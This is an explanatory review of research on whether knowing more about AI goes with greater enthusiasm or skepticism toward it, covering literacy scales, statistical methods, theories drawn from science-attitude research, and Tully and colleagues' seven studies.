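# Does AI Literacy Predict Skepticism or Enthusiasm Toward AI?

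## What AI literacy is and how it, trust and concern are measured

AI literacy means knowing what artificial intelligence (AI) is, how it works, where people use it and where it fails, and being able to use and judge it. Researchers in education, marketing, psychology and health care measure it, often to find out whether people who know more about AI think better or worse of it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that students and online survey-takers with lower AI literacy wanted AI more. Liu, Zhao and Zeng (2026), in *AI literacy as a potential mediator between attitude and self-efficacy*, found that nurses in China with higher AI literacy wanted it more, as most people would expect. The two papers may not contradict each other, because Tully and colleagues tested people's AI literacy, while Liu and colleagues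 asked people to rate their own.

### What counts as knowing about AI

Much of this research builds on *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020), which reviewed 150 documents, including papers, textbooks, course syllabi and opinion polls, to identify what people without a technical background should know about AI. It defines AI literacy as a set of competencies that let a person evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. It lists 17 competencies, grouped under five questions. Jones's *On the Measurement of AI Literacy Among Students in Higher Education* reviewed 39 studies and found that five quote the 2020 paper's definition word for word and 16 more cite or adapt it.

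| Question | What a literate person can do or knows |
|---|---|
| What is AI? | Tell technology that uses AI from technology that does not; discuss what makes a person, animal or machine intelligent; know that AI takes many forms, including robotics and machine learning (software that learns from data); distinguish AI for one domain from AI that would rival people across many |
| What can AI do? | Know which problems suit AI and which suit people; imagine future uses and their effects |
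| How does AI work? | Know how computers represent knowledge; how they reach decisions; the steps of machine learning; the part people play in building systems; the basics of data; that computers learn from data, including one's own; that data needs interpreting; that some systems act on the physical world; what sensors do |
| How should AI be used? | Describe different views on ethical issues such as privacy, jobs, misinformation, bias and accountability |
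| How do people perceive AI? | Understand that people can program AI systems |

None of this requires writing code, and the list includes no attitudes toward AI. By this definition, a literate person could be keen on AI or wary of it. Knowing which problems suit AI includes knowing when not to use it, and someone who can explain the arguments about privacy and jobs has, if anything, more reason to worry than someone who can't.

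Some of the content is out of date. Long and Magerko wrote in 2020 that people remained better than AI at most tasks involving creativity, emotion or social interaction. That was a fair description then, but it would be a poor basis for scoring test answers in 2026. Anyone who turns the competencies into a test has to keep revising it.

AI literacy is easily confused with other kinds of knowledge, such as domain expertise, which is skill in the field where people apply AI. Liu and colleagues surveyed 221 paediatric intensive care nurses, three-quarters of whom had more than five years' experience. Only 24 had received formal training in AI, and 101 had no AI training of any kind, not even self-study. An experienced nurse with no AI training may see at once that an automated warning makes no sense for a patient, but not know how the software produced it. A machine-learning engineer would probably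 understand the software but not see that the warning was wrong.

AI literacy is also distinct from general education. *Development of an AI Literacy Scale Using Multiple-Choice Questions* (Li, Gao and Rau, 2024) reports that scores rose only slightly with level of education among 230 people tested in China, but most respondents held a degree, which left little room for a difference to show. Finney, Mehou and colleagues (2026) tested 6,746 new students at two universities for *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students*. At each university, students who had chosen a science, technology, engineering or mathematics subject scored less than half a point higher, out of 20, than everyone else. The students had barely begun their courses, so the comparison reflects their inclinations more than their training.

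### Wanting AI, trusting it, using it and worrying about it

There are also several kinds of attitude to AI, and researchers don't always distinguish them. Receptivity is willingness to use AI, or to have AI rather than a person do a task. In one study, Tully and colleagues asked participants to rate five tasks, including creating a recipe and training new employees, on a seven-point scale from "definitely prefer the human" to "definitely prefer the AI algorithm". Trust is people's self-reported willingness to depend on an AI system's output or actions. Use is how often people turn to AI, which is usually self-reported.

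Concern is worry about what AI will do to oneself or to society, and it can be about very different things. Tully and colleagues asked people whether they feared that AI would turn against humans. Finney and colleagues asked students how concerned they were about cheating. Both answers could be summarized as "concern about AI".

One person can score high on one of these measures and low on another. A shop manager who has a chatbot draft every letter to suppliers, but rereads each one for invented prices, would score high on use and low on trust. Similarly, in a study of 1,000 people, Tully and colleagues found that those with lower scores on a knowledge test were, on average, slightly more receptive to AI products and also more afraid of AI's effect on humanity. A poll that asked about only one of these attitudes would class the low scorers as enthusiasts or sceptics, depending on whether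 it covered the products or the fear.

The name of a scale can also be misleading. The receptivity score in that study averaged responses to four statements from a survey by the polling company Ipsos: that AI products will profoundly change one's daily life within three to five years, that they make life easier, that their benefits outweigh their drawbacks, and that one trusts companies using AI as much as other companies. The statement about companies concerns trust, and the one about daily life is a forecast that even someone very frightened of AI could agree with. In another study, Tully and colleagues measured receptivity by how often people had used AI over the previous six months, but many people use software because their employer requires it.

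Reliance is how people act on an AI system's advice, regardless of how much they say they trust it. Suppose a program reads 100 X-rays and gets 90 right. A radiologist who accepts all 100 readings over-relies on the program in the ten cases it gets wrong. A colleague who rejects 30 readings, 25 of them correct, under-relies on it 25 times and still accepts five wrong readings. Calibration is how closely someone's reliance on a system matches how often it is right. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of the available instruments, treats reliance as separate from knowledge because a well-informed person can still rely on AI at the wrong moments.

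### Tests and self-ratings

*A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 16 scales. People rate their own AI literacy on 13 of them and answer questions with right and wrong answers on only three. Researchers have since published several more tests, but of the 39 studies in Jones's review, which covers work up to June 2025, 38 still used self-ratings at least in part and five used a test.

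The scale Jones encountered most often was the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale (AILS), by Wang, Rau and Yuan. It has 12 statements, three each on awareness, use, evaluation and ethics, such as "I can distinguish between smart devices and non-smart devices." People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. A few statements are reversed, such as "I do not know how AI technology can help me", so agreeing with them lowers the score. This offsets the habit of agreeing with everything.

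AILS totals range from 12 to 84. The nurses in the study by Liu and colleagues averaged 57.9, well above the midpoint of 48. Those with formal AI training averaged 59.7 and those without it averaged 57.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is weak because only 24 nurses had training, but it is a reason not to treat an AILS score as a measure of what a person has learned.

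Rau, who helped design AILS, later turned it into a test with Li and Gao. Instead of rating the statement about smart devices, respondents had to pick out the smart devices from five options. They gained a point for each option they judged correctly and lost one for each they judged wrongly, so scores on a question could range from −5 to +5 and guessing averaged zero. Li and colleagues made the change because people tended to score high on AILS, probably out of overconfidence. Someone who thinks every gadget with a screen is a smart device could sincerely mark a 7 on the original statement but would lose points on the test.

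The conversion did not extend to the use of AI, which Li and colleagues left to self-report, outside the tested score. It is hard to see what multiple-choice question could replace the AILS statement about using AI skilfully in one's daily work. A good result on a knowledge test does not prove that someone can get useful work out of a chatbot.

Test designers also have to check whether their questions work. Jin and colleagues, who published the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) in 2025, started with 25 multiple-choice questions about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Experts reviewed the questions and their wrong answer options. Jin and colleagues then tested how well each question separated people who knew a lot from people who knew little, and dropped the five that did so poorly. Finney and colleagues gave all 25 questions to their students, and one of the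 dropped questions again separated them poorly. Only 26% of students answered it correctly, and the share was only eight percentage points higher among the strongest students than among the weakest.

Finney and colleagues added three questions on agentic AI, meaning systems that act with less human direction. One was "What makes an 'agentic AI' different from other types of AI?" Answers were scored as right or wrong, regardless of how confident the students felt, and 41% of them got it right.

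Tully and colleagues built two tests of their own. For the first, they wrote 47 candidate questions and cut them to 25 with advice from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. For the second, they described Long and Magerko's 17 competencies to Claude and ChatGPT, had each write a question on every competency, and kept the better question of each pair. Both tests gave results in the same direction, which makes it less likely that the quirks of one set of questions produced the finding.

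Researchers usually assess a scale's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others. AILS reached 0.83 in its original study, and the 20-question GLAT reached 0.77 with the American students. Alpha can't show which of them better measures knowledge, because people who overrate themselves may do so consistently across all twelve AILS items. Verí found that self-ratings and test scores agree only weakly in the few studies that collected both.

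### Reading a correlation

Most of the evidence on AI literacy and attitudes consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the two measures rise together in a straight line; at −1, one falls in a straight line as the other rises; at 0, there is no straight-line relation between them. Among the nurses, self-rated literacy and willingness to use AI correlated at 0.38. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the nurses' self-ratings statistically account for about 14% of the variation in their willingness to use AI.

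A correlation (*r*) near zero can hide a large difference in a small group. In the study by Finney and colleagues, test scores and frequency of AI use for academic work correlated at −0.04. Yet the 61 students who said they always relied on AI averaged 6.9 out of 20, while every other group averaged between 10.9 and 12.0. With 6,746 people in the sample, those 61 were too few to affect the correlation much. The test had no consequences for the students, so some of the 61 may have clicked through without reading, which survey researchers call careless responding. Finney and colleagues did not measure effort, so the number of careless responders is unknown.

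Many papers instead report a regression coefficient, which is the difference in one measure that goes with a one-unit difference in another. Tully and colleagues gave 401 people their 17-question test and asked how often they had used various AI tools, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("on a weekly basis"). The coefficient was −0.095 per correct answer, so someone with 15 right answers scored on average about half a point lower on the usage scale than someone with ten. A coefficient's size depends on its units, so a small number doesn't necessarily mean a weak relation. This one is equivalent to an *r* of about −0.28.

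Researchers call a result statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one as large. In a big sample, even a weak relation can be significant. The link between test scores and receptivity in the 1,000-person study was significant, but its *r* works out at about −0.07, which means that test scores accounted for about half of one per cent of the variation in receptivity.

"Controlling for" something means comparing people who are alike in that respect. In an invented example, two people in their twenties score 8 and 10 on a test and use a chatbot five days a week, while two people in their sixties score 14 and 16 and use it two days a week. Across all four, each extra correct answer is associated with 0.45 fewer days of use a week (*r* = −0.95). Within each age group, though, the higher and lower scorers use the chatbot equally often, so the coefficient is zero after controlling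 for age.

Researchers can control only for what they have measured, and in real data a control can make a coefficient larger or smaller. Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries and found that people were less receptive to AI where AI skills were more common. When they controlled for a United Nations index of income, schooling and life expectancy, the coefficient shrank by two-fifths. Among the 401 individuals, they controlled for general knowledge, desire for autonomy, gender and readiness to adopt new technology, and the coefficient became slightly more negative, moving from −0.095 to −0.110. People who knew more about AI also tended to be readier to adopt technology in general, and that readiness was associated with more use, so leaving it out had hidden part of the negative relation.

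Even a correlation that survives every control has more than one possible explanation. Perhaps knowledge changes attitudes: someone who learns that a chatbot produces sympathetic sentences by matching patterns may find it less marvellous and want it less. Perhaps use builds knowledge, because people who work with AI every day learn what it can do and where it fails. Tully and colleagues point out that this would make frequent users better informed, the opposite of what they found, so it can't explain their result, though it may have weakened it. Or perhaps people who already like AI choose to read about it. Liu and colleagues tested a model in which a positive attitude leads to literacy and literacy leads to confidence, but a one-off survey cannot establish that order, and they say their analyses are not causal.

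Careless answering may also affect both measures. On a test with four options per question, a person who clicks at random gets about a quarter of the answers right. On a five-point usage scale, the same person averages 3, while the average among the 401 participants was about 1.8. A few dozen random clickers would therefore look like people who know little about AI and use it a great deal. Tully and colleagues put an attention check at the start of that survey, which would catch some of them but miss anyone who stopped paying attention later. To find out whether knowledge itself changes attitudes, researchers have to randomly assign some people to a lesson on AI and others to no lesson, then measure both groups afterwards.

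## What theory and earlier technologies would lead us to expect

Researchers have debated since the 1980s whether people who understand science and technology view them more favorably. Most of their evidence concerns science in general, genetically modified (GM) food, nuclear power and climate change, but it helps in judging four accounts of how AI literacy might affect attitudes toward AI.

### Four accounts of what knowledge does

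According to the knowledge-deficit model, people resist a technology because they don't understand it, so teaching them about it will raise support. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, connect the model with surveys that found Europeans and Americans knew little textbook science, at a time when scientists feared that public suspicion would lead to funding cuts. One true-or-false statement in such surveys was that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while genetically modified ones do. Anyone who answers "true" has a reason to fear GM tomatoes, and a single biology lesson could remove that reason.

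The demystification account predicts the opposite, because understanding how something works removes the wonder that was part of its appeal. The idea comes up in research on AI because AI can seem magical to people who know little about it. Its nearest forerunner is a theory about whole societies, which holds that while a country is industrializing, people see science as the way to prosperity, and the more they know about it, the more they admire it. Once the country is rich, they take science for granted, and knowledge can lead to scepticism as easily as to optimism. This is a weaker claim than demystification, because it implies that the link between knowledge and approval fades rather than reverses.

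On the calibration account, learning about a system moves people's trust in it toward its real accuracy. Suppose one AI tool transcribes speech correctly 95% of the time, another finds the right legal precedent 60% of the time, and people who know nothing about either expect both to be right 80% of the time. Learning about the tools should raise trust in the transcriber and lower trust in the legal tool. A survey that measured only trust in "AI" would average the two changes and might find almost no effect.

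The identity account starts from the social consequences of holding an opinion. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) points out that one person's view of climate change has no effect on the climate but can lose that person friends. Colleagues might shun an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worried about warming, or an English professor in Boston who called it a hoax. Most people are therefore better off believing what their group believes, and those who are good with evidence and numbers are better at finding support for that belief and explaining away evidence against it. If so, disagreement between groups should be greater among people who know more.

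### Attitudes to science in general

Allum and colleagues analysed the raw data from 193 national surveys, carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004, instead of pooling published results. This let them control for age, gender and education in the same way throughout and avoid the bias that arises when journals prefer striking findings. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a science quiz were on average 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science and technology. If both scores follow a bell curve, someone better informed than 84% of the population would on average be more favourable than about 53% of it.

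The link depended on the subject. General science knowledge predicted attitudes to science as a whole with a coefficient of 0.14, but it had almost no relation to attitudes to GM food and a slightly negative one to attitudes to environmental science. The environmental scale included the statement that science will fix environmental problems without people having to live very differently. A well-informed person could reject that as unrealistic without being hostile to science.

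Quizzes on biology and genetics predicted attitudes to GM food better than general science quizzes did, with a coefficient that works out to about 0.07. Allum and colleagues conclude that knowledge of a particular field matters most for opinions about that field. However, the biology quizzes also predicted attitudes to environmental science better than the general ones did, which they found strange. This suggests that studies of attitudes to AI should test knowledge of AI rather than rely on years of schooling or a general science quiz.

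They also tested the theory that a country's wealth affects the link between knowledge and approval. An earlier study of 11 European countries had found the link weakest in the richest and poorest countries, but across 40 countries, national income made no difference to it. This is only weak evidence against demystification, because the test compared countries and did not measure wonder.

*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with a 2018 survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries. The standardized coefficient was 0.158, and people who knew more were more positive about science everywhere except Morocco. However, the survey was not designed to test knowledge. Of the three questions used to measure it, one asked whether studying diseases is part of science, one asked whether the respondent had heard of vaccines, and one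 asked respondents to rate how well they had understood a definition of science that the interviewer had just read out.

The deficit model is therefore right that people who know more about science tend to view science in general more favorably, but the association is weak, and it shrinks or disappears for some technologies. It can also reverse, as in a study cited by Sturgis and colleagues in which people who knew more about biofuels thought them riskier. The surveys are correlational, so they don't show that teaching people more raises support, and Allum and colleagues deliberately make no causal claim.

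### Climate change and group loyalty

Scientists are worried about climate change, so the deficit model predicts that people who know more science will worry more. Kahan and colleagues tested this on a representative sample of 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk of climate change on a scale from 0 to 10 and took a science quiz and a 14-problem mathematics test. Concern fell very slightly as scores rose (*r* = −0.05 for science and −0.09 for mathematics).

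They then divided people by their values. Those who favoured equality and collective action rated the risk at 7.4 on average, while those who favoured clear social ranks and individual self-reliance rated it at 3.15. Concern rose with scientific and mathematical ability among the egalitarians (*r* = 0.08) and fell among the individualists (*r* = −0.12). The gap over nuclear power also widened with ability. The identity account predicts this pattern, but knowledge widened the gap at most slightly. Values separated the groups by more than four points on a ten-point scale, whereas ability accounted for less than 1.5% of the variation within either group.

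Researchers disagree about how far the pattern extends. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) looked at six issues in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. On stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, liberals and conservatives with more science education were further apart than those with less, though the climate analysis included only 141 people. They found no wider gap on GM food or nanotechnology, which had caused controversy but had not become party issues.

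Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, studied a wider range of issues, 17 in all, in two samples of Americans. They measured how well people reasoned and checked whether better reasoning went with more belief in one party and less in the other. They found this pattern on none of the issues in the sample of 691 people, but found it on global warming, evolution and the Big Bang in the sample of 1,018. Better reasoning was correlated with more belief in global warming among Democrats (*r* = 0.40) and less among Republicans (*r* = −0.16). Nearly half of the larger sample had failed an attention check. Pennycook and colleagues included them in the analysis but report very similar correlations among those who passed.

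The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. In 2017 Kahan and three co-authors published an experiment in which people had to read a table of results from an invented study, for example on whether gun control reduced crime. People who were good with numbers read the table more accurately, but not when the right answer went against their politics. By 2023 one other team had replicated this, six had failed to and three had mixed results. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, then ran the experiment on 2,355 Americans from a high-quality representative panel, using five political topics. People were nine percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side, so political loyalty did bias them. But numerical ability helped equally whether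 or not the answer suited their side. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found no significant sign that numerate people were more biased toward their own side, though that result was inconclusive.

The 17 issues also provide some evidence for the calibration account. In both of Pennycook and colleagues' samples, people who knew more science were more likely to accept that vaccines (*r* = 0.21 and 0.25) and GM food (0.23 and 0.18) are safe, and more likely to reject detoxing (0.23 and 0.21) and essential oils (0.16 and 0.17). Pennycook and colleagues count this as support for the deficit model, which they take to mean that ignorance leads people to reject scientific conclusions. The results do not support a cruder version, in which knowledge makes people like things more, because people who knew more were more selective about health products rather than keener on all of them.

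*The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* provides more direct evidence. In this experiment, participants judged scientific claims that someone else disputed. On average, they believed a claim less if the person disputing it had relevant expertise, and less if that person had no vested interest. But only participants with greater scientific literacy made these distinctions. The sources were people, though, and judging a person's motives may be a different skill from judging software.

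### Genetically modified food and misplaced confidence

All four accounts concern what people know, but opinions may depend as much on what people think they know. On GM food, actual and perceived knowledge differ.

In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how concerned they were about it. They then had participants rate their own understanding of GM food and answer 15 true-or-false science questions, five of them on genetics. Participants who were more opposed tended to score lower on the test (equivalent to *r* = −0.21) but rate their understanding higher (equivalent to *r* = 0.29). The test alone would have supported the deficit model, while the self-ratings alone would have suggested that understanding GM food turns people against it.

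The test had little to do with farming, so opponents who knew a great deal about pesticides or patents could still have scored poorly. But in a follow-up with 537 people, 73% of those with concerns gave food safety or health as their main reason, and the results were almost the same when Fernbach and colleagues analyzed only that group. They found the same pattern for gene therapy. In France and Germany, self-rated understanding again rose with opposition, but the fall in test scores was not statistically significant. Among 499 other Americans asked about climate change, neither self-rated understanding nor test scores were significantly related to opinion.

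*Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (Light et al., 2022) found that the strongest opponents of the scientific consensus across seven issues also scored low on knowledge tests but rated their own knowledge highly. It found the same pattern in attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and precautions. But *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion* found that people who thought they knew more were more likely to accept that GM food is safe. In the 144-country survey by Sturgis and colleagues, people who rated their knowledge higher also had more positive views of science.

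*People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to reconcile these results. Fernbach and colleagues' scale began at "no opposition", so it could not separate enthusiasts from people who didn't care. Fonseca and colleagues asked 2,051 British adults about genetics on a scale that ran from strongly negative to strongly positive. Self-rated understanding was high at both ends and lower in the middle, but only the enthusiasts' test scores justified their confidence. Few people were at the negative end (47 on one question and 29 on the other), but the pattern remained when the researchers drew equal numbers from each group. This suggests that people who feel well informed tend to hold strong opinions, whether positive or negative. Few people are strongly hostile to science as a whole, so most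 confident people are admirers. In Fernbach and colleagues' American sample, about nine in ten people reported at least some opposition to GM food, so many of the confident people were opponents.

### What each account predicts for AI

| Account | Higher scores on an AI test should go with | A lesson about AI should | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | More receptivity and trust, less concern | Raise support | High scorers who want AI less, or lessons that lower support |
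| Demystification | Less receptivity, above all for uses that seem magical | Make AI less wondrous and therefore less appealing | Lessons that reduce wonder but leave the appeal intact |
| Calibration | More trust where AI is accurate, less where it is not | Reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance | Trust that moves the same way however accurate the system is |
| Identity | A stronger version of one's own group's view | Widen the gap between groups | Groups that move together as they learn |

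The identity account applies only if groups have taken sides. GM food and nanotechnology show that a technology can be controversial without groups doing so. These groups could be professions as well as political parties. Illustrators and software engineers, for example, could each develop a shared view of AI that a colleague would find awkward to reject.

The calibration account is the hardest to test with an opinion survey, because the researcher has to know how accurate the AI is at the task in question. That accuracy also changes quickly. Someone who carefully learned a chatbot's weak points in 2023 and hasn't checked since would probably rely too little on its successors.

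More than one account can be right at once. Tully and colleagues found that people who scored low on AI literacy were both more receptive to AI products and more afraid of AI. The deficit model would explain their fear, and demystification would explain their receptivity.

Self-rated knowledge needs a separate prediction. If AI resembles genetics, people who feel well informed about it will hold stronger opinions than everyone else. A survey could then link self-rated knowledge to either enthusiasm or scepticism, depending partly on which strong opinion is more common among its respondents.

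## Studies that test what people know about AI

The main evidence that people who know less about AI want it more comes from the 2025 paper by Tully and colleagues. Most people expect the opposite. Tully and colleagues asked four groups whether people who know more about AI want to use it more, less, or neither. "More" was the most common answer in every group: 67% of 63 users of X, 73% of 30 LinkedIn users, 74% of 38 business students and 64% of 301 people on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. All 36 executives they asked at a large European insurer also said they would target new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

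### The seven studies

Six of the seven studies used one of the paper's two multiple-choice tests. The 25-question test includes questions about where "the cloud" keeps people's data (in a large server farm) and what the technology for faking video of a real person is called (deepfake). It also goes beyond AI, with questions on a security standard for payment cards and an American health privacy law. The 17-question test includes questions about which of four things does not run on AI (a basic calculator) and what supervised machine learning learns from (labelled data). Someone who guessed every answer would average 7.5 on the longer test, which includes five yes-or-no questions, and 4.25 on the shorter one.

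The paper reports regression coefficients, which are hard to compare because each study used its own scale. Each coefficient has a t-value (the coefficient divided by its standard error), which can be converted to a correlation using r = t/√(t² + df), where df, the degrees of freedom, is close to the number of participants. In Study 4, for instance, t = −10.80 and df = 1,004, so r = −0.32.

| Study | Participants | Measure of knowledge | Measure of receptivity | Correlation (r) |
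|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Index of AI "talent" | Agreement with four positive statements about AI | −0.60 |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25 questions | Willingness to have a chatbot do written assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | 17 questions | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 American adults | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a person, five tasks | −0.32 |
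| 5 | 1,000 people on Prolific | 17 questions | Agreement with the same four statements | −0.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a person, 26 tasks | −0.19 |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | 17 questions | Preference for AI over a person, ten tasks | Negative for some tasks, positive for others |

Among individuals, the link between AI knowledge and receptivity ranges from moderate to barely detectable, and its strength seems to depend heavily on how receptivity is defined. Studies 3 and 5 used the same 17 questions, and participants in both averaged about 12.5 right answers with the same spread, so the test itself doesn't explain the difference in their results. The correlation was −0.28 when receptivity meant having used particular tools and −0.07 when it meant agreeing that AI products are useful and trustworthy.

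Study 1 has the highest correlation but is the weakest evidence. It measures literacy with an index from the news company Tortoise Media that combines the number of people with AI job titles, programming activity and course-taking, using data from sites such as LinkedIn, GitHub and Coursera. A country with many AI engineers can score well even if most of its poll respondents know little about AI. The poll dates from late 2021, before the public had ChatGPT. Countries with many AI engineers also tend to be rich and well schooled, and schooling was itself linked to lower receptivity. In one version of the analysis, each extra year of schooling went with about four percentage points less agreement. With only 27 countries, it is hard to separate these influences. Even a reliable pattern among countries would not show that better-informed people within each country are less receptive.

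The student study addresses the question more directly. Each student read a one-page report by ChatGPT, then rated how they would use such a tool, if it were free, for four assignments: an opinion piece on vegetarianism, a report on the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, a love poem set in Venice and a story about adolescence. The scale ran from not using it (1) to submitting its text unchanged (5). Students with ten more right answers on the test tended to give ratings about half a point lower. Students with lower test scores were also more likely to say they would use the tool at all, so the result does not only reflect better-informed students wanting to check and rewrite its output. But many universities would treat submitting the text unchanged as cheating, so the scale also measures how students feel about academic honesty.

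In Study 6, Tully and colleagues gave the test to some people before the questions about receptivity and to others afterwards. The order made no significant difference, which matters because a hard test could temporarily put people off AI.

### Magic, awe and mediation

Tully and colleagues explain the link with a version of the demystification account. Writing a love poem normally takes feelings, so to someone who knows little about AI, a chatbot that writes one appears to have them. This makes the chatbot seem magical, and the resulting awe makes the person want to use it.

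Participants in Study 4 rated how far they agreed with seven statements, such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry." People with lower test scores agreed more (r = −0.34). Study 5 repeated six of the statements and added four about awe, including one about getting goosebumps. Lower scorers again found AI more magical, and they also found it more awe-inspiring (r = −0.21 for both).

They then used mediation analysis, which divides a relation between two things into a part that runs through a third and a part that doesn't. In Study 4, they first estimated that AI seemed 0.09 points less magical on a seven-point scale with each extra right answer. Next, they estimated how much receptivity rose with each point of magic among people with the same test score. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, the part of the link that runs through magic. To find its margin of error,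 the software drew 1,006 participants at random from the data, allowing repeats, recalculated the product, and did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results lay between −0.03 and −0.01. That range excluded zero, so the indirect effect was statistically significant.

The path through magic was fairly small, accounting for roughly a tenth to a third of the whole link of −0.10 per right answer. In Study 5, the path through magic and then awe (−0.05 to −0.02) was about as large as the whole link, which was only −0.04.

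Mediation analysis also cannot establish the order of events, since people who already like AI may call it magical because they like it. Another problem is that some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which alone can make two questionnaires correlate. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026) describe this problem in psychiatric surveys in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*. Agreeing with the statements about magic, awe, receptivity or fear of AI always raises the score, so a habitual agreer would score high on all four. People who scored low on AI literacy in Study 5 did report more magic, awe, receptivity and fear. However, they also rated AI as less capable, and a preference for the high end of any scale should have raised that rating as well.

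A supplementary experiment tested the mechanism more directly. Tully and colleagues asked 1,032 Americans how likely they would be to have AI write a song for a friend's birthday. Half had first read about AI music as something enchanting and magical, the other half as something practical and efficient. If seeing AI as magical causes the link between lower AI literacy and greater willingness to use it, the link should be stronger in the first group. The correlation was stronger there (r = −0.12 against −0.06), but a difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The result is inconclusive, though Tully and colleagues call it directional evidence for their theory.

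People who know less about AI do not seem to be more receptive to it because they overrate it or are unaware of its dangers. In Study 5, people with higher scores thought AI more capable of seven tasks, such as composing a song and piloting a plane (r = 0.15), and feared it less (r = −0.11), yet were slightly less receptive to it. When Tully and colleagues compared people with similar fears and similar views of AI's capability, the negative link between scores and receptivity grew stronger. A follow-up with 202 people found that higher scorers also considered it more ethical to give tasks to AI. The capability result is less certain, because another follow-up, in which 203 people judged 26 tasks, found no relation (r = 0.04). Still, neither study suggests that low scorers overestimate what AI can do.

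### Tasks that seem to need a human being

If people who score low on AI literacy are keener on AI because it seems magical to them, the gap between low and high scorers should shrink for tasks that don't seem to require distinctly human traits. In Study 6, people said whether they would rather have AI or a person make the key decision in 26 tasks, such as predicting whether a joke is funny and recommending a romantic partner. A separate group of 100 people rated how much each task called for distinctly human traits, like a sense of humour, or traits that people and machines share, like logic. Low scorers were keener on AI overall, but the gap was smaller for tasks that relied on shared traits.

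In Study 7, Tully and colleagues tested this more carefully. They randomly assigned participants to rate either the more human or the less human tasks from ten pairs written by Claude, with each pair drawn from one line of work. In news, for example, one group considered an opinionated editorial and the other fact-checking. In health care, the tasks were end-of-life care and the analysis of test results. Each extra correct answer was associated with a preference for AI that was 0.12 points lower on a seven-point scale for the more human tasks and 0.08 points higher for the others. Compared with someone who got seven questions right, someone who got 13 right would be about 0.7 points less keen on AI for the editorial and about 0.5 points keener on it for the fact-checking.

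This result means that knowledge does not simply make people cooler toward AI. It fits the theory about magic, but it fits the calibration account at least as well. Someone who has learned that software is good at calculation and poor at comforting the dying would give it only the first job, even if AI had never seemed magical to them. Study 7 did not measure whether people found AI magical or felt awe, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also didn't measure how well AI performs the tasks, so it can't show that the better-informed people chose well.

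Part of the result may come from how the test was written. One of the 17 questions is about where AI typically excels. The right answer is pattern recognition, and the wrong ones are emotional understanding, moral reasoning and creativity. Anyone who believes that AI is creative therefore loses a mark, and would presumably also be happier to see it design a fashion collection. The education blogger Stephen Downes (2025) objected more generally that the paper's finding is circular if being AI literate partly means being sceptical.

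Tully and colleagues' appendix partly addresses whether the link between AI literacy and receptivity is circular. They pooled several of their studies and divided each test into technical questions and questions on limitations and ethics. In the 25-question test, the two parts predicted receptivity about equally well. In the 17-question test, the questions on limitations and ethics predicted it better, but the technical questions also predicted it (p = 0.003). Knowing how a machine learning model is trained is not a form of scepticism, so the link can't be wholly circular.

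### Chatbots and less familiar tools

Of the seven studies, only Study 3 measured what people had used rather than what they would prefer. It covered five kinds of tool: image generators, productivity tools, website design services, health apps for things like sleep and meditation, and writing assistants such as ChatGPT. Tully and colleagues averaged the answers into a single score. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalyzed the public data and found that the average hides a large difference.

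About two-thirds of the participants had used a writing assistant in the previous six months. For each of the other four tools, 65% to 78% had not used it in that time. Inouzhe Valdes found the same overall negative link with several statistical models, then estimated it separately for writing assistants and for the other tools. The main model was an ordered logit, which treats answers such as "never" and "once or twice" as ranked categories without assuming equal steps between them. It controlled for age, income, gender, general knowledge and desire for autonomy.

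Test scores had no clear link to the use of writing assistants (β = −0.090, p = 0.387), but they had a strong negative link to the use of the other tools (β = −0.377, p < 0.001). A person who scored one standard deviation higher, or about two and a quarter more questions correct, had 0.68 times the odds of ever having used a given one of these other tools. If the lower scorer had a 50% chance of having used it, the higher scorer's chance would be about 40%. The predicted chance of never having used such a tool rose from 50% for people two standard deviations below the average score to 82% for people two above. For writing assistants, it rose from 27% to 35%.

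The result for writing assistants depends on the controls, however. When Inouzhe Valdes used the original paper's controls, which leave out age and income and include readiness to adopt new technology, the link became clearly negative (β = −0.290, p = 0.010). As with the overall score, that readiness had probably masked part of the negative relation. Which figure is right depends on whether the question is about people in general or people equally keen on new technology. People who knew more about AI did not clearly use chatbots less overall, but they did use them less than others who were equally keen on new technology.

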